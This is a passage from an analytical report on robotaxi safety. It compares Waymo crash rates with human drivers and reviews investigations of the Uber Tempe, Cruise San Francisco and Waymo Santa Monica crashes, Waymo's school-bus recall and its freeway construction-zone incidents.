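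The same calculation with the institute's figures gives a reduction of only 22 percent in the responding role, and the margin of error includes zero. If Waymo's cars caused some of those crashes, the true reduction is larger. Waymo's figures are therefore good evidence that its cars avoid many crashes that other drivers would have started, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the comparison. The figures also don't show how the cars avoid these crashes, which could be by braking sooner or by approaching the intersection more slowly.

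Jang found a possible sign of early braking. In collisions between vehicles on crossing straight paths, the automated vehicle was stationary at impact in 20 percent of cases, compared with 0.4 percent for human-driven vehicles. Some of the automated vehicles may have stopped in time and then been unable to get out of the other vehicle's way, though others may have just been waiting.

Sobriety, attention and moderate speed are more likely than a response a few tenths of a second faster to explain Waymo's reduction in single-vehicle crashes, which is as large as its reduction at intersections. Single-vehicle crashes usually begin when a driver goes too fast, falls asleep or loses control, with no sudden action by anyone else. Driverless cars do hit objects, but mostly without injuring anyone. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, an NHTSA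 analysis of 1,493 crashes, counted 88 in which a driverless vehicle hit something other than a pedestrian, an animal or a parked vehicle.

The pedestrian result most closely resembles the case of the parked van. Seven injury crashes instead of 93 is a large reduction, and either quick braking or slowing down beside parked vehicles could have produced some of it. In the Chandler simulations, the model of an attentive driver avoided every pedestrian collision that Waymo's system avoided.

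### Collisions from behind

In most rear-end crashes involving automated vehicles, another vehicle hits the automated one from behind. Wiacek counted 262 rear-end crashes involving a driverless vehicle, and the driverless vehicle was in front in 256 of them. Jang looked only at crashes with an airbag deployment, a towed vehicle or at least a minor injury. In these, automated vehicles hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times that another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers as a group, the two numbers are equal.

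This imbalance could mean that automated vehicles rarely hit the vehicle ahead, that other drivers hit them unusually often, or both. Crash rates can distinguish between these explanations. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did, with 2 such crashes compared with about 22 expected at the human rate. Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40 percent less often, but the confidence interval runs from 65 percent less to 3 percent more.

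Waymo's figures suggest that its cars are hit from behind about as often as human-driven cars. At the human crash rate, they would have been in 169 front-to-rear crashes and would have been the vehicle in front in about half of them, or 85. They were actually in 88. If they were in front in 98 percent of those, as in Wiacek's count, they were hit from behind about 86 times. On that assumption, Waymo's 48 percent reduction in front-to-rear crashes comes from its cars almost never hitting the vehicle ahead.

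An automated vehicle that brakes quickly and hard can leave a close follower too little distance to stop, as the calculation for two cars showed. If this happened often, Waymo's cars should be hit more often than others, but neither set of figures shows that. Hard braking could still cause some of these crashes without raising the average if smoother driving prevented others.

The vehicle's movement at impact doesn't show whether hard braking contributed to a rear-end crash. Wiacek found that 78 percent of the driverless vehicles hit from behind had stopped, 13 percent were moving at a lower steady speed and 9 percent were slowing down. Many were waiting at lights or in traffic. But a vehicle that braked hard a second earlier also counts as stopped, and a follower who runs out of room often hits it just after it stops. Jang found that automated vehicles were stationary in 52 percent of their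 rear-end crashes, compared with 65 percent for human-driven vehicles, and saw no sign that abrupt braking had distorted the results. That comparison also leaves out how hard the vehicles had braked beforehand. Vehicle logs could show this, but none of these analyses used them.

Other drivers' behaviour may contribute too. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) cites three studies in which people followed automated vehicles more closely than human-driven ones. The researchers in one study thought drivers were exploiting the vehicle's caution. Closer following would cause more collisions even if automated vehicles braked as people do. However, Scanlon and colleagues cite a large study of ordinary cars in which those with AEB were hit from behind slightly less often than those without it, so automatic braking does not necessarily cause more of these crashes.

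### Rival explanations

Faster response is one of several differences between Waymo's cars and the human drivers in these comparisons.

| Explanation | What the comparisons do about it |
|---|---|
| Obeying speed limits | Nothing. The human rate includes people who speed. |
| Sobriety | Nothing. Nobody knows how many miles drunk drivers cover. |
| Constant attention | Nothing. The human rate includes distracted and drowsy drivers. |
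| Route choice | Both exclude freeways. Waymo adjusts for location but not for time of day. |
| New vehicles | Neither adjusts for vehicle age, but insurance claims provide a separate test. |
| Unreported minor crashes | Waymo adds unreported injury crashes to the human rate. The institute removes minor crashes from Waymo's. |

Vehicle age explains little of the gap in claims between Waymo's cars and human drivers. Waymo describes a study of 25 million miles, written with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Against only human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. By these figures, drivers of the newer cars had roughly 14 percent fewer property-damage claims and 20 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, much smaller reductions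 than Waymo's.

Empty cars also lower the injury rate, because nobody inside can get hurt. Nearly half of the driverless Waymos in the institute's reportable crashes had no one on board. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off an airbag fell by about as much as injury crashes. Empty cars therefore probably don't explain most of the drop in injury crashes.

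The remaining explanations are harder to separate because a crash rate is a single number. Suppose that obeying speed limits prevents 30 percent of crashes, sobriety prevents 25 percent of the rest, and constant attention prevents 40 percent of what then remains. The crash rate falls to

0.70 × 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.32

of the human rate, which is the institute's result, with no contribution from faster response. If the three effects are 20, 15 and 25 percent instead, a faster response that prevents 37 percent of the remaining crashes gives the same total:

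0.80 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.63 = 0.32

More miles would make the 0.32 figure more precise but wouldn't show which set of numbers is right. Comparing Waymo's cars with sober, attentive people would help, but Waymo says no one has mileage data for such drivers. Another test would compare software releases that respond at different speeds, but Waymo combines its releases because dividing the miles would weaken the statistics, and any new release probably changes much more than response time.

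### The 2020 estimate of preventable crashes

Researchers at IIHS started instead with the causes of crashes by human drivers. In *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020) used detailed investigations of American crashes from 2005 to 2007. Mueller (2022), in *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety*, gives the sample size as 5,471 crashes. In each crash, at least one vehicle needed towing and someone had called emergency medical services.

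The researchers sorted drivers' errors into five groups: sensing a hazard, predicting what others would do, planning (which includes choosing a speed), carrying out a manoeuvre, and incapacitation by alcohol, drugs, illness or sleep. They then imagined that every vehicle was automated, sensed perfectly and could not be incapacitated, but otherwise made the same mistakes as people. Such vehicles would prevent the 23 percent of crashes that involved only sensing errors and the 10 percent that involved incapacitation, or 33 percent in total. Many of the remaining crashes involved planning errors (41 percent of all crashes), poor execution (23 percent) or wrong predictions (17 percent), and some involved more than one of these.

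The sample left out crashes between midnight and 6 a.m., when drunk and drowsy driving is common, so the 10 percent may be too low. The assumption of perfect sensing biases the estimate upward. In TTNews' *Study*, the robotics researcher Missy Cummings called even one third too generous, because cameras, radar and lidar can all miss the same obstacle.

PAVE's *Statement on IIHS Study and Potential of AVs to Prevent Road Deaths* (2020), from a group whose members develop automated vehicles, objected that the estimate was far too low because developers can program a car never to speed or break traffic laws. PAVE added the 38 percent of crashes that involved speeding or illegal manoeuvres to the estimate and got 72 percent. But a driver can speed and make an illegal manoeuvre in the same crash, so adding the shares for speeding and illegal manoeuvres counts some crashes twice. Removing one error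 also doesn't always prevent the crash. PAVE also described the result as a share of road deaths, although the sample covered all crashes that met its criteria, most of them not fatal.

IIHS and PAVE disagreed less than a reader might infer from their numbers. IIHS had already said in *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) that automated vehicles could prevent more crashes if designers put safety ahead of speed and convenience. PAVE replied that designers would do so.

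Waymo's crash rates support PAVE's expectation, at least for one company on city streets. The reductions of 68 and 82 percent are well above one third, even though Waymo's cars shared the road with human drivers who still made mistakes. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the 2020 estimate assumed that every vehicle was automated and covered the whole country, including freeways. Still, a car with perfect sensing that otherwise drove like a person would be unlikely to reach Waymo's rates. Much of the reduction probably comes from choosing safer speeds, obeying traffic laws and predicting other road users well. The 2020 study has no separate category for attentive drivers who did the right thing too late, so it doesn't estimate how many crashes a faster response alone would prevent.

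## Crash investigations

Crash rates combine the effects of quick braking, caution and sobriety, but an investigation of a single crash can sometimes separate them. An automated vehicle keeps time-stamped records of what its sensors detected, how the software classified it, what action the planner selected and what the brakes and steering did. Investigators can use these records to determine whether sensing, classification, planning or actuation failed, and whether a faster response would have changed the outcome. One crash cannot show how often the same failure happens. Investigators also choose severe or unusual crashes and do not examine cases in which the car stopped in time.

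### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an experimental ADS killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

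The sensors worked well. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was nearly 110 metres away and travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). At that speed, a driver who responds in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 54 metres to stop.

The software then misinterpreted what the sensors had detected.

| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
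| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8–2.7 s | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's path |

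Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could no longer calculate a direction of travel. Two positions half a second apart would have shown that the object was crossing the road, however it was classified, since at 1.5 m/s the woman would have moved 0.75 metres. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

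The decision to brake came too late partly because Uber had built in a delay. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned a path around the woman to the right. By 1.2 seconds before impact, that path was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as needing to brake harder than 7 m/s², or to increase deceleration by more than 5 m/s² each second, to prevent a collision. To prevent false activations, the software then held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard and searched for another path. It gave the operator no warning during this pause.

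When the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the hardest braking Uber permitted could not have prevented the collision. Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to reduce the impact speed, so the software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

The NTSB found no mechanical fault in the brakes, but Uber's limits on their use would have made even an immediate response weak. When the software registered the emergency, the car was travelling at 43 mph with about 22 metres left. Tempe police calculated that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road. If it had braked that hard at once, with 0.3 seconds for the brakes to build up, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 11 mph (17 km/h). Under Uber's limits, deceleration would have taken 1.4 seconds to rise from zero to 7 m/s², and the impact speed would have been 30 to 35 mph. Removing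 the one-second pause before braking would therefore have achieved little unless the brakes could also build up faster.

The Volvo's own AEB might have prevented the crash, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated its AEB with 20 variations of the woman's movement. The AEB braked 1.4 seconds before the original impact. In 17 variations, this slowed the car enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so the result is probably somewhat optimistic. Even so, Volvo's production AEB would probably have saved her life, although it would have started braking more than 4 seconds after Uber's radar first detected her.

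The operator, who was the last safeguard, had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed and to allow for people crossing anywhere. It also removed the pause, let braking force build up four times as fast and kept Volvo's AEB switched on. When Uber simulated the crash with newer software, the simulated car began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact and avoided the woman. None of the changes NTSB describes relied on a faster computer. Uber reported no increase in false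 alarms after removing the pause, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

Uber's earlier crashes showed little sign of this failure. The company's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber recorded 37 crashes and other incidents in automated mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. NTSB could explain how the software failed to respond to a person crossing the road, but not how many other people crossing the road it had responded to correctly.

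### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it. Cruise (2024) gave California regulators a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which drew on a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

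According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the Cruise car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan before the Nissan hit her. Exponent attributed the Cruise car's collision with the pedestrian to the Nissan throwing her into its path. Fortune (2024) reports that the Cruise car stopped after detecting her.

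The car then moved again because the software had misinterpreted the impact as a side collision. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent found that the software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. Pulling over after a minor side collision gets a car out of traffic, but here the brakes, steering and motor carried out a decision based on an incorrect assessment of the crash.

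A faster computer would only have started the Cruise car's second movement sooner. Uber's one-second pause was dangerous because its car was moving toward a person, but a pause could have helped the Cruise car, which was stationary. Staying stopped in a traffic lane carries some risk of a rear-end crash, but it gives the software, or a person watching remotely, time to find out what the car has hit. Cruise recalled the software in November 2023. According to NHTSA, the company said its cars might try to pull over after a collision when they should stay where they were.

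NHTSA also investigated whether Cruise's cars took appropriate care around pedestrians in the road. In this crash, the Cruise car was already tracking both the Nissan and the woman before the Nissan hit her, so slowing down then might have left it more room to stop.

The early briefings show how much investigators depend on the operator for information. By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Staff played or tried to play the full video for officials that day but did not point out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that poor internet connections probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing the video clearly and in full. An official who saw only the first part would have seen the car hit the pedestrian and stop.

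### Santa Monica, January 2026

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). It braked, hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

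Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* says that the company's system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and that the car braked hard, slowing to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before it hit her. By this account, sensing, interpretation, the decision to brake and actuation all worked. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h).

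These speeds imply a difference in response time. Suppose the car and the human driver both approach at 17 mph, or 7.6 m/s, and brake at a constant 8 m/s² as soon as they respond. The distances they cover while braking are

17 to 6 mph: (7.60² − 2.68²) / 16 = 3.16 metres

17 to 14 mph: (7.60² − 6.26²) / 16 = 1.16 metres

The car therefore starts braking 2.0 metres before the driver does, and at 7.6 m/s it covers that distance in 0.26 seconds.

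Waymo's post gives neither response time. If the car needed 0.3 seconds, the driver would have needed 0.56 seconds and the girl would have appeared 5.4 metres ahead. The driver's time is close to the 0.63 seconds Waymo's formula gives for a sudden surprise, so the company's claim is plausible. With the same distance and response times, a lower approach speed would have changed the outcome as follows.

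| Approach speed | Impact speed, 0.30 s response | Impact speed, 0.56 s response |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 16 mph | Stops just short | 12 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops 0.6 m short | 10 mph |
| 14 mph | Stops short | 7 mph |
| 13 mph | Stops short | Stops just short |

A driver approaching at 14 mph would have hit the girl at about the same speed as the Waymo car did, and one approaching at 13 mph would not have hit her. Slowing down by 3 or 4 mph would therefore have offset the car's whole advantage in response time. The Waymo car would also have stopped just short of her if it had approached at 16 mph.

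These results do not depend much on the assumed values. If the car needed 0.5 seconds instead of 0.3, the slower driver would stop short from just under 14 mph. If both braked at 6 m/s², the difference in response time would grow to 0.35 seconds, but the driver would still stop short from about 13 mph. However, the calculation attributes the whole difference in impact speed to response time, so the true difference in response time could be larger or smaller if Waymo's model and the real car braked with different force or built up that force at different rates.

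The calculation also assumes the girl was standing still. She came from the car's left and was near its right headlight when it hit her, so she had almost crossed its path. If the car had arrived slightly later, it might have missed her without stopping, as happened in most of Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash.

The lower impact speed still mattered, because the risk of a serious or fatal injury on Monfort and Mueller's injury curve is about 9 percent at 14 mph and 3 percent at 6 mph. The curve covers people aged 16 or over, so the risks for a child may differ.

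### The speed near the school

NHTSA is investigating whether the car drove cautiously enough for the conditions, including whether it should have been going more slowly. The document opening the investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), notes that the crash happened during school drop-off, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. NHTSA is also examining how Waymo's system is meant to behave around schools, whether it keeps to speed limits there, and what the car did after the impact.

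Waymo's comparison with an attentive driver cannot show whether a human would have approached at a different speed, because its human model starts at the same speed as its car. Other evidence supports the company. The car was travelling 8 mph below the 25 mph speed limit. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, said in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars, unlike many people, obey the speed limit in school zones, and that a faster car would have hit the girl much harder.

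A 15-mph zone ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) before the point of impact. At the speeds in the calculation, the car left that zone less than 2 seconds before the impact. The girl was hidden, but the queue of vehicles was a reason to expect children. Driving 100 metres past the queue at 13 mph instead of 17 would have taken 4 seconds longer.

Neither federal inquiry appears to have published a conclusion. NTSB was still investigating the probable cause when it released its preliminary account on 3 March 2026. NHTSA opened its own investigation on 28 January. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026), a Reuters story from 9 November, mentions that investigation but gives no outcome. The agencies' descriptions also differ. NHTSA wrote that the child ran from behind a double-parked SUV, while NTSB, using video from the school and the car,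 describes a line of vehicles waiting at a stop sign. Drivers might expect children to get out of a double-parked SUV or a waiting vehicle, but investigators still have to determine what the car could detect as it approached.

### Stopped school buses

Some failures occur even when the software has plenty of time to respond. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side of the bus. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on while the signals were still active.

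In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed the problem to a software release that reached most of its fleet in mid-September and changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and moved the car to clear a path. The cars had detected the bus and begun to yield, so the fault lay in how the software interpreted the situation and chose between waiting for the bus and clearing its path. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November 2025.

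A person made the mistake in a later incident in Austin, Texas. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on 12 January 2026. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. It waited for the assistant, who wrongly answered "No", and then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

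Five human-driven vehicles passed the same bus during that stop. Claims Journal reported that Austin's school district had recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars. Determining whether the cars pass stopped buses more often than human drivers do would require knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered.

A regulator can act on a repeated failure even when the total is low. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether Waymo's update had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. The Austin incident suggests these later cases may not all have the same cause.

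### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past signs closing the entrance ramps. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo said its software had failed to recognise the construction zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

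Faster computing would not have corrected either error. A car that prioritizes the wrong hazard can still steer quickly and precisely into a closed lane. The cones and signs were in place before the cars arrived, so this was a failure of conflict avoidance, even though no collision followed.

Five of the Phoenix cases happened on one day, and all seven Bay Area cases happened on another. Cars in a fleet run nearly the same software, so when one misreads a closure, others that reach it are likely to make the same mistake. The thirteen entries are therefore weaker evidence of how often the software fails at closures in general than thirteen independent errors would be, though they are better evidence that a single flaw can put several cars in the same dangerous place within hours.

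Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software in June. The new version was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered another active construction closure, on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. According to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), the state's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones. Waymo replied that the recent construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries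 or collisions, and also paused its freeway service in other states. California will keep the ban until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem.
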